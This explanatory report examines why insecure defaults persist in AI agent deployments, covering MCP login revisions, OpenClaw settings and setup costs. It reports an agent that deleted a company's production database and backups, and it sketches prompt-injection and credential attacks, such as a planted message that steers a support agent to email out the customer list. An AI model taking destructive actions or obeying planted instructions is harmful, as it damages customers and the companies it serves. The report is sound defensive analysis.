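# Why insecure convenient defaults persist in AI agent deployments

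## Agents, credentials and defaults

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a database, an email account or a shell (a program that runs typed commands). People use agents to write software, answer customers, keep calendars and run office systems. Agents need access to do this work, and many people who set them up grant more than the work requires. For example, they leave a server open to anyone who finds its address, share one permanent key among several agents, or let agents run commands directly on the company's own machine. Each of these practices has a safer alternative, but the looser arrangement often stays in place, partly because of the software and partly because of the habits, costs and incentives of the people who deploy it.

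The word "agent" was vague for years. Willison (2025), in *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, settled on "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." An LLM, or large language model, takes in text and produces text. In the loop, the result of each action goes back into the model, which picks the next action, until a stopping condition ends the run. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, divides the system into a model and the "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools. This second part, the runtime, is ordinary code. It matters a good deal for security because it carries out the actions that the model can only describe in text.

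### One action from start to finish

A retailer might set up a customer-service agent that can read the customer database, send email and run short scripts, for instance to add up someone's invoices. A customer writes to complain that the shop charged her twice for one order. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes what usually happens next with agents of this kind.

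The message arrives at a gateway, the component that controls who may talk to the agent. The runtime then combines the agent's standing instructions, descriptions of its tools, the earlier conversation and the new complaint into one text and passes it to the model. A tool, here, is an executable program that takes a defined set of arguments. The model responds with a structured request to run the order-lookup tool with this customer's address as the argument. The request has no effect outside the model until the runtime reads it and starts the tool. The tool sends the database a query together with a credential, a piece of data such as a password, key or token that proves the right to make the request. The database checks that the credential is valid and returns the orders. The runtime adds them to the text, the model finds the duplicate charge and requests the email tool, and the email service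 checks a separate credential before it sends the apology. Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard, but the order of events is much the same.

The database receives a credential, but not the complaint or the model's reasons for making the request, and it does whatever the credential allows. Security engineers call what a credential allows its scope. They call most credentials secrets because a password or key works for anyone who has it, including a thief. A static API key is the simplest kind of secret, a long string that works until someone revokes it and usually grants broad rights.

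The standard rule for how wide the scope should be is the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* in 1975. Under this principle, every program should run with the smallest set of privileges it needs to finish its job. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that narrow grants limit the damage from an accident or error and leave investigators fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege. For the retailer's agent, least privilege means permission to read order records, but not to change them or open the payroll tables.

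Instructing an agent to leave payroll alone does not reliably keep it out of payroll. As Pirch and colleagues point out, only the model applies such instructions, so text it reads later can override them.

### Four settings

Whoever deploys the customer-service agent settles four separate matters, knowingly or otherwise.

| Setting | Convenient choice | Secure choice |
|---|---|---|
| Who may call the agent | Anyone who can reach its address, with no login | Only customers and staff who have signed in |
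| Which credential it carries | The company's permanent master key to the database, shared with other agents | A credential of its own that expires and allows only the reading of order records |
| Where its commands run | Directly on the company's server | In a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits which files and networks a program can reach |
| When it must ask a person | Never | Before a costly or irreversible action, through a permission prompt, which holds the action until a person approves it |

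Developers commonly choose the convenient way to handle credentials. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) presents a test system designed to model ordinary practice in agent frameworks, the software kits developers use to build agents. In that system, the main agent receives one broad credential and passes it unchanged to its tools and any sub-agents it starts, and the agent's own reasoning determines what is permissible. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) instead recommends narrow, short-lived credentials. OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant a program limited, expiring access without sharing a password, is one way to provide them.

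*Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026) sorted agent frameworks by how far they separate an agent's commands from the host machine. In 17 percent, the commands run directly on the host. Another 45 percent start a separate process, which gives only partial separation, 31 percent use a container (a package that gives a program its own view of the file system), and 7 percent use WebAssembly, a format that lets the runtime grant capabilities one at a time. So about six in ten offer less separation than a container. These figures describe how developers built the frameworks, not how many deployers turn on the stronger options. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) adds an easy precaution that works with any of these designs, which is to run the agent under a service account with few rights, so that even a command that escapes can access little.

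Permission prompts are the most visible of the four settings. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found them in 15 of 21 agent products. Most of the 15 ask for approval of single commands or calls, which can mean dozens of prompts in one programming task. Over time, this can cause approval fatigue, in which users pay less attention after many similar requests. The retailer could ask for approval less often, for example before any email to more than one recipient.

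Securing one setting does not secure the others. *AgentWorm* (2026) examined 36 real configuration files for agents. In 29 of them, the operator had turned on a login for callers, but none of the 36 enabled a sandbox or restricted which commands the agent could execute. The sample is small, but the paper's confidence interval still puts the true share below 10 percent for each of these two protections. The operators who turned on a login had thought about security, or at least about strangers, but a login does not limit what the agent does with a legitimate caller's message.

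### What counts as a default

Wang and colleagues define a default as what a system does before any user configuration, and they distinguish three stances. An open default allows every action until the user restricts something; their example is the coding agent Aider, which comes without a sandbox. A closed default refuses actions until the user grants access, as OpenAI's coding agent Codex does with the network. Anthropic's Claude Code falls in between, allowing common actions and asking about dangerous ones.

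People often confuse defaults with three other things. One is the software flaw, where the code fails to do what its designers meant, whereas an insecure default does exactly what they meant. MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses does include insecure defaults, under *CWE-1188*. The entry explains that developers choose open values to make a product easy to use out of the box, and assume that the administrator can or should change them later. Its code example contains both a flaw and an insecure setting. A login page written in the programming language PHP marks a visitor as authorized if the password is right, but the programmer forgot to mark everyone as unauthorized to begin with. Attackers can exploit this flaw only if a PHP setting called register_globals is on, because that setting lets a visitor's request fill in the missing value. The programmer has to fix the flaw, but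 PHP's maintainers could deal with the setting for everyone by changing the default, and current versions of PHP ship with it off.

In a misconfiguration, someone tries to protect the system but gets it wrong, like an engineer at the retailer who picks a "read-only" database role without noticing that it can also read payroll. In a deliberate override, a user knowingly turns off a protection, and several coding agents have a mode for this. Wang and colleagues list two such modes, the YOLO mode of GitHub's Copilot CLI and the Auto-Run mode of the code editor Cursor, among open defaults. By their own definition that is a mistake, since a user must switch either one on. The distinction matters because a vendor can fix an open default by shipping a different value, whereas a user who wanted the approval prompts gone will probably switch them off again.

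Copied configuration files make it harder to say what counts as a default. Suppose the retailer's engineer pastes in a file from a tutorial and the agent ends up with no login, though she made no decision about logins. The missing login is the vendor's default if changing the shipped value today would give a different result to someone who followed the same steps tomorrow. If the tutorial's file leaves out the login setting, it would, and the vendor can fix the problem by changing the default. If the file contains a line that turns logins off, the tutorial's author has made the choice for every reader, and only correcting the tutorial will help. The two cases feel the same to the engineer, and both help explain why insecure settings last.

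The other case is software that comes in more than one form. OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant that runs on its user's own machine, uses no sandbox by default. Nvidia's NemoClaw runs the same assistant inside a container image, a package of a program and the software it needs, which restricts its access to files and filters its network traffic. A user who accepts the defaults therefore gets a sandbox with NemoClaw but not with OpenClaw. A statement about "OpenClaw's default" is incomplete unless it specifies the version and how it was installed.

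Nanobot, a smaller assistant of the same type as OpenClaw, has a sandbox that works only on Linux. Its developers leave it off by default so that the program behaves the same on Windows and macOS, but their documentation recommends turning it on. Pirch and colleagues did so when they attacked four such assistants, and Nanobot withstood all five attacks aimed at sandboxing, while OpenClaw withstood none. This is good evidence for sandboxes, but little evidence that Nanobot is safe with its default settings, because they leave the user without a sandbox.

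### How broad access turns into harm

Excess access is hard to notice. Saltzer and Schroeder made this point when they argued that systems should refuse access unless someone has granted it. A mistake in a rule that grants permission turns away a legitimate user, who complains, while a mistake in a rule that forbids something lets access through, and in normal use nobody may ever notice. The retailer's agent answers customers just as well with the master key as with a narrow one. The difference appears only when something goes wrong, which can happen in three main ways.

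The agent may simply make a mistake. In April 2026 a Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for rental businesses. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a register of AI incidents, the agent had misinterpreted a routine task, and the outage lasted 30 hours. The agent used a token for Railway, the company that hosted the data. In heise's *AI agent deletes data*, Crane, speaking for PocketOS, said the company had created the token only to add and remove web domains, and that Railway gave no warning that the token could also delete stored data. If so, the power to delete data was a default that PocketOS had never asked for.

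An attacker can steer an agent by planting instructions in an email, web page or document that the agent reads, a technique called prompt injection. It works because a model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, and current models cannot reliably tell them apart. Suppose a retailer with 40,000 customers uses an agent to answer support messages, and one message tells the agent to email the whole customer list to an outside address. If the agent's credential opens every customer record, one successful message exposes all 40,000 people, whereas a credential limited to the record of the customer who is writing exposes only one. Requiring customers to log in does not prevent the attack, because the attacker may have a valid account. A permission prompt might stop the email if the person answering it reads it.

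The remaining route does not involve the agent. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes how an intruder broke into Railway itself in October 2026 and obtained and decrypted stored variables from as many as 1.85 percent of customers' workspaces, around 100,000 of them. Programs on a hosting service commonly keep their keys in such variables. Whoever steals the retailer's database key this way can query the database directly, bypassing the login, the sandbox and the prompts. Only the key's scope, its expiry date and how quickly someone revokes it limit the loss.

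"Insecure" means insecure against a stated threat. An agent with no login that accepts connections only from the laptop it runs on may be perfectly reasonable, so long as its owner trusts the other programs there and no web page open in the browser can reach it. The same setting is reckless on a public server. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings to prompt a careful review, and allowed that contracts or barbed wire could provide part of the protection. NIST likewise grants that not every threat applies to every agent. Even specialists name the threat less often than they should. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed permission systems for agents and found that six stated no threat model.

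All four convenient choices are clearly insecure for the retailer, because its agent reads messages from the public, holds personal data and can write to any address in the world. Safer settings exist but are not used. Least privilege has been in textbooks for half a century. Wang and colleagues found adjustable limits on what the agent can access in 16 of the 21 products they examined, and Pirch and colleagues concluded that well-established operating-system techniques would mitigate many of the weaknesses they exploited.

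## What agent frameworks and protocols ship with

One explanation for this gap is that people tend to keep the settings that agent software ships with. On this account, the makers of agent software win users by making the first run short, so they ship settings that let an agent do something useful within minutes. Those settings stay in place after the agent moves from a trial on a laptop to a company's customer records, so an insecure setup can last for years without anyone preferring it.

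### Why people keep the setting they start with

The classic evidence comes from pensions and organ donation. *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2001) studied a large US company that began automatically enrolling new employees in its retirement savings plan in the spring of 1998. Before then, employees had to sign up. Under the new system, the company put 3 percent of their pay into a low-risk fund unless they opted out or chose differently. Of those hired after the change, 86 percent took part, compared with 49 percent of those hired in the year before. Most of the new participants also kept the default contribution rate and fund, a combination that very few earlier employees had chosen.

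Johnson and Goldstein (2003), in *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, asked 161 people in an online experiment whether they would be organ donors. When the default was "not a donor", 42 percent ended up as donors, compared with 82 percent when the default was "donor" and 79 percent when there was no default and people had to choose. So most of the people who stayed non-donors would probably have agreed to donate if the form had made them decide. Similarly, an engineer who leaves an agent without a login might well have chosen one if the installer had asked.

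Later work confirms the effect but finds it less uniform. *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 studies and found a substantial average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, with wide variation between studies. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) examined automatic enrollment over longer periods. Many employees changed jobs and withdrew their savings, and the lasting gain in saving was only about 0.6 percent of income. Defaults therefore determine the first choice more reliably than the long-run result. But an insecure default on an exposed server can do harm even if someone later changes it, because an attacker needs to find the server only once.

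Unlike pension savers, engineers have the skill to change a setting, and sometimes the duty. But an agent framework has far more settings than a savings plan, and a permissive setting produces no symptoms.

A more direct objection is that many users loosen strict defaults, for example by turning off approval prompts that interrupt them. A later section on those prompts covers the evidence. The objection does little to weaken the explanation of why loose settings last, which depends only on people leaving loose settings alone. It matters much more for the remedy, because it suggests that shipping strict settings would change fewer deployments than the pension figures might imply.

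### Frameworks that leave authorization to the developer

What an agent framework leaves out is as much a default as what it switches on. *Delegation Without Trust* compared four widely used products by asking how much damage an attacker could do after taking complete control of the model's output. It considers four kinds of attack, which the retailer's customer-service agent can illustrate:

- In a confused deputy attack, a customer's message persuades the agent to use a permission it legitimately holds for the attacker's purpose, such as emailing out the customer list.
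- In token theft, the attacker copies the agent's credential and uses it from another machine.
- In privilege escalation, planted text leads the agent to obtain or use access that its task never required, such as the payroll tables.
- In the compromise of a sub-agent, the attacker takes over a helper that only had to look up one invoice but holds everything the main agent holds.

All four attacks in Dantuluri and Sundi's paper succeeded against the baseline system, where every agent shares a single broad credential. This was inevitable because the baseline had none of the protections they were testing. Their comparison of real products is more informative. They ran the framework LangGraph with a fixed script in place of the model to test what the framework would let a hijacked model do, and the out-of-scope tool call went through. They did not run CrewAI or AutoGen, but they read the code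 that executes tools in both and found no built-in authorization. For MCP, they read the July 2026 login rules.

They scored each product against eight requirements. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of them by default. MCP did somewhat better.

| Requirement | What it means | MCP's login rules |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable delegation | Every agent's authority leads back to a grant by a person | Partial |
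| Narrowing | A sub-agent can receive less access than its parent, never more | Absent |
| Bound credentials | A stolen credential does not work for another program | Partial |
| Short lifetimes | Credentials expire soon after issue | Provided |
| Rotation | Keys and secrets change automatically | Partial or absent |
| Revocation | Withdrawn access stops working promptly everywhere | Partial or absent |
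| Audit | A tamper-evident log ties each privileged action to whoever delegated it | Partial or absent |
| Checks outside the model | Ordinary software, not the model, decides whether a call may go ahead | Partial |

Some cells have two entries because the paper rates MCP twice, and the two ratings disagree on rotation, revocation and audit. The ratings are interpretations of a specification, and another reader might fill in some cells differently. Even the "provided" rating applies only to servers whose developers have adopted the login rules, which MCP makes optional.

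Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product that enforces this kind of control, so they have an interest in finding that frameworks lack it. But a separate audit reached a similar conclusion. According to *Delegation Without Trust*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* and found that, by default, none of them checks each call and its actual arguments before running it.

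Neither finding proves that the makers left authorization out to please new users. They don't present any of the three frameworks as an authorization system. A general-purpose framework also can't come with rules specific to one company, such as that the retailer's support staff may read orders and its accountants may read payroll, so somebody has to supply them. But the makers could ship a framework that refuses a tool call until the developer has declared who may make it. They chose instead to let the call run if the developer does nothing.

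In a simulated company with 8,100 possible actions, a hijacked sub-agent holding the shared credential could perform all of them. When Dantuluri and Sundi added a broker that issued each sub-agent a narrower credential and checked every tool call, a hijacked sub-agent could perform 1.5 actions on average. They acknowledge that the ratio depends on the sizes they chose for the company and the tasks. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to respond. Computing time therefore doesn't explain why frameworks ship without such a check, but the work of running the broker and an identity system might.

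### How login came to MCP

MCP's published revisions show how its maintainers weighed convenience against access control over almost two years. Anthropic released the protocol in November 2024 with two ways of connecting an agent to a tool. One of them, stdio, suited a single laptop. The agent's application, called the client, starts the tool's server as another program on the same machine, and the two exchange messages over standard input and output, the text channels that an operating system gives every program. Outsiders have no address to connect to, and the client would gain nothing by proving its identity to a program it had just started. If the server needs a key for an outside service, it reads the key from the environment variables it receives at launch.

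The other way uses HTTP, where the reasoning fails because a server on the internet can receive requests from anyone who finds its address. Suppose the retailer moves its order-lookup server from an engineer's laptop to a public host so that the whole support team can use it. The server still holds the database credential. A stranger who requests a customer's orders doesn't need to steal that credential, because the server will use it to query the database and return the result.

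The first version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) supported HTTP connections but had no login. Its specification, Model Context Protocol (2024), states that authentication and authorization were "not currently part of the core MCP specification", that the maintainers were considering how to add them, and that clients and servers could agree on their own methods in the meantime.

The March 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol added an authorization framework based on OAuth 2.1 and replaced the HTTP connection with a more flexible one (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2025). It made authorization "OPTIONAL" (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Servers that communicate over HTTP and support authorization "SHOULD" follow the OAuth rules, and local servers should continue to read credentials from the environment. In standards documents, "MUST" is binding, "SHOULD" allows exceptions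 for good reason, and "OPTIONAL" leaves the decision to whoever writes the software.

The maintainers tried to make the secure option convenient. OAuth normally requires a client application to register with a login service before anyone can use it there. An agent may encounter a server that its makers have never heard of, so the maintainers recommended a way for clients to register automatically, arguing that manual registration "would create friction for users". This complicates the second step of the default argument, because makers who want a short first run can shorten the secure setup instead of dropping the protection.

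The June 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol required clients to name the server for which they want a token (Model Context Protocol, 2025). If a token worked on any server, a dishonest company whose shipping calculator the retailer's agent uses could take the agent's token and try it on the order server. The revision also classified MCP servers as OAuth resource servers, which check tokens, and added a way for clients to find the separate authorization server that issues them. The November 2025 revision made authorization servers easier to find by supporting OpenID Connect, a common standard for signing in (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2025). Login was still optional in both the June revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025) and the November revision (Model Context Protocol, *Authorization*, 2025).

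The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) announced its most recent revision, dated July 2026, with a group of changes they called "authorization hardening". One of them addresses a mix-up attack, which tricks a client that uses several login services into sending one service's secret code to another. Clients must now compare the name of the service in the response, when the response includes one, with the name they recorded at the start. The maintainers also began to retire the automatic registration they had recommended in 2025. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the replacement, in which a client identifies itself by a web address where the login service can read a description of it.

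With all this in place, a login under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) runs as follows. The retailer's agent requests a customer's orders from the order server without a token. The server refuses, tells the client where to find the login service, and should also name the scope it needs, such as permission to read orders. The client opens the login service in the support worker's browser and names the order server as where it will use the token. The worker approves. The client receives a code, checks where it came from, exchanges it for a token and repeats the request. The server must confirm that the token was meant for it before returning the orders. If the agent later needs to change an order, the server should refuse again and name the additional scope, and the client can ask the worker to approve only that scope.

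That is least privilege, provided the server's developer names a scope in the refusal, which the login rules mark as "should". Otherwise, the client requests every scope that the server advertises. The maintainers intend that list to hold only the minimum for basic use, but a developer who fills it with everything the server can do will give out broad tokens by default, without having decided to.

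Through all these revisions the maintainers improved login but never made it compulsory. A server on the public internet with no login still conforms to the protocol. Making login optional is reasonable in some cases, since a local server gains little from it and a server that publishes bus timetables may not need it. The maintainers could have written a stricter rule for HTTP servers that hold private data, though a specification cannot identify which servers those are. *Delegation Without Trust* cites a measurement by Zhou and colleagues, who found that over 40 percent of 7,973 remote servers exposed their tools without a login. We would expect this if developers skip optional steps, but the figure does not distinguish forgotten logins from unneeded ones.

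New rules also take time to reach running software. In January 2026, Stack Overflow (2026) described the June 2025 revision as more widely implemented than the November one. Example code also spreads settings. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* describes the project's official example servers as teaching material that is not ready for production, but a developer who copies one can easily miss that notice.

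### The dispute over running commands

The laptop arrangement had another consequence, which led to a public dispute in April 2026. A client starts a local MCP server by running a command, and the MCP project's official code libraries for Python, TypeScript, Java and other languages include a function that takes a program's name and arguments and starts it. On a laptop, the person supplying the command normally owns the machine. But developers also used the libraries to build web applications in which a visitor can add an MCP server by entering its configuration on a page. If the application passes the visitor's text to the function, the visitor can run any command on the application's host.

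OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* called this a flaw in the kits themselves, passed on to everyone who builds with them. OX, which sells security products, reported running commands on six live production platforms. Four of its ten entries on affected products describe attacks through a web page that required no login, so the danger in those cases came from two convenient settings combined. OX counted more than 7,000 publicly reachable servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. The larger number is best read as an upper limit, because an attack also requires an application that lets outside text reach the command, and a server count does not show how many servers run one.

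OX wanted the problem fixed in the kits. *Ox Security Report*, on the security blog flyingpenguin, lists the four changes OX proposed. The kits would start only programs declared in a fixed file, or would block high-risk programs by default. Developers would have to switch on a "dangerous mode" before passing changeable arguments to the function. Marketplaces for MCP servers would require a signed description of each server. OX says Anthropic declined, called the behavior "expected", and described the way the kits start programs as a secure default that leaves developers responsible for cleaning their input.

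The MCP project sets out its position in Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy*, a general document that does not mention OX. The policy states that a malicious local server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run". It adds that the local connection "is not a sandbox" and that anyone who runs servers with reduced privileges has to enforce the separation. Cantina quotes the maintainers' meeting notes of March 31, 2026: "STDIO = arbitrary local binary execution." Cantina also describes a rule that client applications with one-click installation of local servers must show the exact command, mark it as dangerous and obtain the user's explicit approval.

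The maintainers have a good case that this is not a bug, since a function meant to start programs works correctly when it starts one. Calling this behavior a "secure default" is harder to defend. The function is safe when whoever supplies the command also owns the machine, which is true on a laptop but not when commands come through a web form. The approval rule has the same limit because it protects a person at her own computer, but a hosted application may have nobody there to read the command.

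OX's best argument is that a change in the kits would reach every project that updates them, while otherwise each project has to notice and fix the problem alone. Three of the ten products on its list had a patch when it published. Its proposal to block risky programs looks weaker, partly because of its own evidence. Upsonic, one of the ten, already had a list of permitted commands, and attackers could get around it by passing arguments to npx and npm, ordinary tools that can download and run other people's packages. The "dangerous mode" switch is more promising because it would not have to recognize a bad command. Instead, developers would have to make a decision at the point where outside text enters the command. Some would switch it on without thinking, but they would at least be making an explicit choice instead of accepting a default.

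Responsibility for such a change is also less clear than the headline of OX's report suggests. Anthropic created MCP but donated it to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, as Tom's Hardware noted.

### OpenClaw, strict outside and loose inside

Some of OpenClaw's defaults are strict, which counts against the claim that makers ship whatever is easiest. According to its maintainers' *Security* page, as it stood in October 2026, the gateway on a regular installation accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, and container images are a deliberate exception. OpenClaw's longer guide gave the same default for the gateway in May 2026. Security reports have often said that OpenClaw listens on all network addresses by default, which would let any machine that can reach it try to connect. These pages don't rule that out for earlier releases, but by May 2026 it was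 wrong for regular installations.

The exception has a technical reason. A container has its own private network, and a program that accepts connections only from inside the container is normally out of reach even for the computer's owner. The image therefore has to accept connections from outside the container, and the owner has to restrict who can reach it. This is easy to get wrong on a rented server because, according to the guide, traffic to a port published by Docker, the container software, takes a different route from ordinary traffic, so the firewall rules that protect the rest of the machine may not apply to it. An owner could close the port in the firewall, think the gateway was protected, and still leave it open to the whole internet.

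A gateway that can be reached from the internet may still be protected, though. According to the guide, the gateway requires a login by default and refuses connections if the owner has set none up. The setup program creates a token even for an installation that only the owner's machine can reach. A stranger who writes to the assistant through a chat app receives a pairing code, and the assistant ignores the message until the owner approves. So a scan that counts OpenClaw gateways on the internet includes both protected and open ones unless it also tests the login.

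Trusting local connections causes problems in OpenClaw, as it did with MCP. OpenClaw automatically approves new devices that connect directly from the same machine, for the owner's convenience. Many people who want to use their assistant from elsewhere put it behind a reverse proxy, a program that receives outside requests and forwards them. If the proxy runs on the same machine, a stranger's request can look local. The gateway now checks for signs of forwarding and withholds automatic approval when it finds them.

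OpenClaw's defaults are loose after login. The May guide describes the sandbox as opt-in. It also states that in a trusted, single-owner setup the agent may run commands on the host without asking, and calls this "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself". The appeal to user experience (UX) shows that convenience shaped the setting. It doesn't show whether the setting won OpenClaw any users, and the second step of the default argument still rests more on makers' stated reasons than on measurement.

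The maintainers justify the loose settings with a threat model in which one trusted person runs one gateway. If only the owner can give orders, asking the owner to confirm them adds little. But other people's words also reach the model. In the same guide, the maintainers warn that prompt injection works even when nobody else can message the assistant. They recommend a sandbox for any agent that handles untrusted input, which includes any assistant that reads its owner's email. Their advice is therefore stricter than their default for most of what people want from OpenClaw.

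Setup time can't be the whole reason for that difference, because the guide offers a hardened configuration to copy and paste, under a heading that gives the setup time as 60 seconds. The configuration keeps the gateway local, blocks commands from running, and disables the tools that handle files and automation. This removes most of what makes the program interesting. A new user who started with it would have a chat assistant that could do very little on the computer, and might not see the point of installing it.

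Even in the ordinary version of OpenClaw, one setting can have two defaults. If the configuration file doesn't specify how to handle direct messages, they all go into one shared conversation, so one person's messages can appear in the assistant's replies to another. But unless the owner has already chosen a value, the setup program writes a stricter one that keeps each sender's messages separate.

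## What it costs to set up scoped access

A deployer can ignore a sandbox setting and still have a working agent, but an agent can't read orders from a protected database until somebody decides how to give it access. The retailer's engineer has three main options for connecting the customer-service agent to the order server: no login, a static API key, or OAuth. They require very different amounts of work before the agent can read its first order. Whether the extra work is worth it depends on who has to do it, how long the agent will run, and what a thief could do with the credential.

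### No login and a static key

With no login, setup ends when the engineer starts the order server at a public address, and nobody else has to do anything. The agent's client first exchanges version numbers and lists of features with the server in a handshake. It then requests the list of tools and calls one, and the server queries the database with its own credential. Anyone on the internet can send the same three requests and get the same answers.

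A static key takes a few more minutes to set up. An administrator creates the key on the service's settings page and pastes it into a configuration file on the machine where the agent runs. The agent's software reads the file at startup and attaches the key to every request. The service looks up the key and allows any request the key covers.

*The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind* (Winterford, Vakil and colleagues, 2025), a report from the identity company Okta, found that any other user of the same computer could read the default configuration files of Claude Desktop, Cursor and VS Code. An agent's key also tends to belong to the account of the person who created the key. When that person leaves and the company deletes the account, the key often stops working, and so does the agent.

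A static key doesn't expire, but its access can still be limited. Many services let the administrator restrict a key when creating it, which may take only a minute or two. A permanent key that can only read orders is far less dangerous than one with full access.

### OAuth, step by step

OAuth replaces the pasted key with a procedure involving the user, the client, the server that holds the data, and an authorization server, which signs users in and issues tokens. The authorization server may belong to the retailer or to an outside identity company. The login outlined earlier, under the July 2026 rules of the Model Context Protocol, breaks down into eight steps, and most of them can fail if somebody leaves out part of the work:

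1. The client finds the authorization server. When the order server refuses a support worker's first request, it points to a document that names the authorization servers it accepts. The client reads that document, then fetches a second one that lists the addresses for signing in and collecting tokens. The order server's developer has to publish the first document. Without it, somebody has to type the address into the client, and Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, warns that an attacker could trick an agent into using the wrong one.
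2. The client identifies itself. Its maker may have registered it with the authorization server in advance or published a description of it on the web, or the client may register automatically. If none of these works, the client should prompt the user to enter the registration details, which a support worker is unlikely to have.
3. The client prepares a one-time proof. It generates a long random value and keeps it, and sends only a hash of it, a scrambled version that nobody can practically reverse. The client's maker writes this code, but the operator of the authorization server has to insist on the proof. If clients can skip it, anyone who intercepts the code in step 5 can use it.
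4. The user consents. The page where the support worker approves the access should show her which program is asking and where the result will go, or she may approve an impostor. Her consent comes only once, and as Dissanayaka points out, the agent may act on it hundreds of calls later in ways she never pictured.
5. The client exchanges a code for a token. The client returns the code that reached it through the browser, together with the random value from step 3, and receives an access token. The operator has to make each code work only once, because otherwise someone who copies a used code may get a token too.
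6. The order server checks the token on every request, including its audience, which is the server that the token is for. A developer who skips the audience check will accept tokens that users granted for some other service.
7. The client refreshes its access. Access tokens should expire quickly. A refresh token lets the client collect new ones without the worker, but the operator of the authorization server may choose not to issue any. She then has to sign in again, and an agent working overnight would stop until she did.
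8. The client stores the tokens. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) recommends the encrypted credential stores built into Windows and macOS. A refresh token in a plain file has much the same weakness as a static key in one.

To set this up, the support worker logs in and clicks once. According to the security firm Trail of Bits, signing in through a browser is usually much simpler than editing a configuration file. The developer of the order server and whoever runs the authorization server do most of the work.

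Atlassian, which makes project management software, is an example of that division. Before it offered an MCP server, outside developers had published one that ran on the user's machine. According to Winterford and colleagues, that server used a password if its configuration file contained one, then a personal token, and OAuth only if it found neither. Its developers said they had put convenience first. Atlassian's official server accepts only OAuth, so its users no longer copy secrets into files. Atlassian did the setup work once for all its customers, and the outside developers had less reason to do that work.

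However, OAuth does not guarantee narrow access. On the remote servers that Okta's researchers assessed, an agent could reach everything that the user who approved it could reach, so if the support worker can open the payroll tables, her agent can too. Someone at the retailer still has to define a scope such as "read orders" and write the code that enforces it, which adds to the setup work.

### When the work pays

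The choice between a broad static key and scoped access comes down to a comparison of costs. Scoped access pays when

F < T × λ × (L_broad − L_scoped)

F is the extra cost of setting up scoped access, T is the number of years the agent will run, and λ is the chance in any year that its credential leaks and someone misuses it. L_broad is the loss if the leaked credential is a broad key, and L_scoped is the loss if it is a scoped one. The right-hand side is the loss that scoped access avoids, on average, over the agent's life.

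To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose setup takes an engineer two days and costs $1,600, the chance of a leak is 2 percent a year, and a leak costs $50,000 with a broad static key and $10,000 with a scoped one. Scoped access then saves an expected 0.02 × $40,000, or $800 a year, and recovers its setup cost in two years. An engineer who expects her prototype to last six months would be spending $1,600 to avoid $400 in expected losses, so the static key is the rational choice. If the prototype is still running after four years, scoped access would have avoided $3,200 in expected losses and been the better choice.

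She may not know how long the prototype will last. If it will run for either six months or four years, setting up scoped access at the start saves money on average only if the four-year life is at least 43 percent likely. A better plan is to start with the key and switch to scoped access as soon as the company decides to keep the agent. Switching at six months, with three and a half years to go, still avoids $2,800 for $1,600. But someone has to make that decision, and prototypes often run longer than planned without anyone making it.

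The rule also depends on recurring costs. If keeping the login working costs $300 a year, the annual saving falls to $500 and payback takes more than three years. At $800 a year, scoped access never recovers its setup cost. Logins need upkeep because the MCP maintainers have published four versions of their login rules since March 2025, and because short-lived credentials cause outages when nobody renews them. *1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance* (Atwell, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 US technical staff in which 38 percent said that problems such as expired or revoked credentials for programs had disrupted services at their company. One network administrator described a major outage that began when an agent's credential expired.

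If ten agents, each with its own credential, connect to the same order server, the developer's $1,600 comes to $160 per agent, and the setup pays for itself in about ten weeks. This helps explain why a vendor with thousands of customers builds OAuth while a team with a single agent doesn't. The rule also includes only losses that the person deciding would bear. If customers bear most of the $50,000 loss, the retailer has less reason to spend the $1,600.

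The same arithmetic does not justify leaving out the login on a public server with private data. Suppose creating a key takes half an hour of work, worth $50, and lowers the yearly chance that a stranger reads the customer records from 20 percent to 2 percent. If that breach would cost $50,000, the key reduces the expected loss by $9,000 a year and repays its cost in about two days. Setup cost can therefore explain why people choose a static key over OAuth, but not why anyone would knowingly leave valuable data open. If cost drives these decisions, most servers without a login should hold little worth stealing.

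### What remote MCP servers use

The largest count of live servers somewhat supports that prediction. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for signs of MCP on FOFA and Shodan, two search engines that index internet-connected machines. They found 28,715 candidate addresses, sent each one the opening handshake, and kept the 7,973 that gave a valid reply. Two of the researchers then checked a random sample of 100 by hand, and one was not an MCP server.

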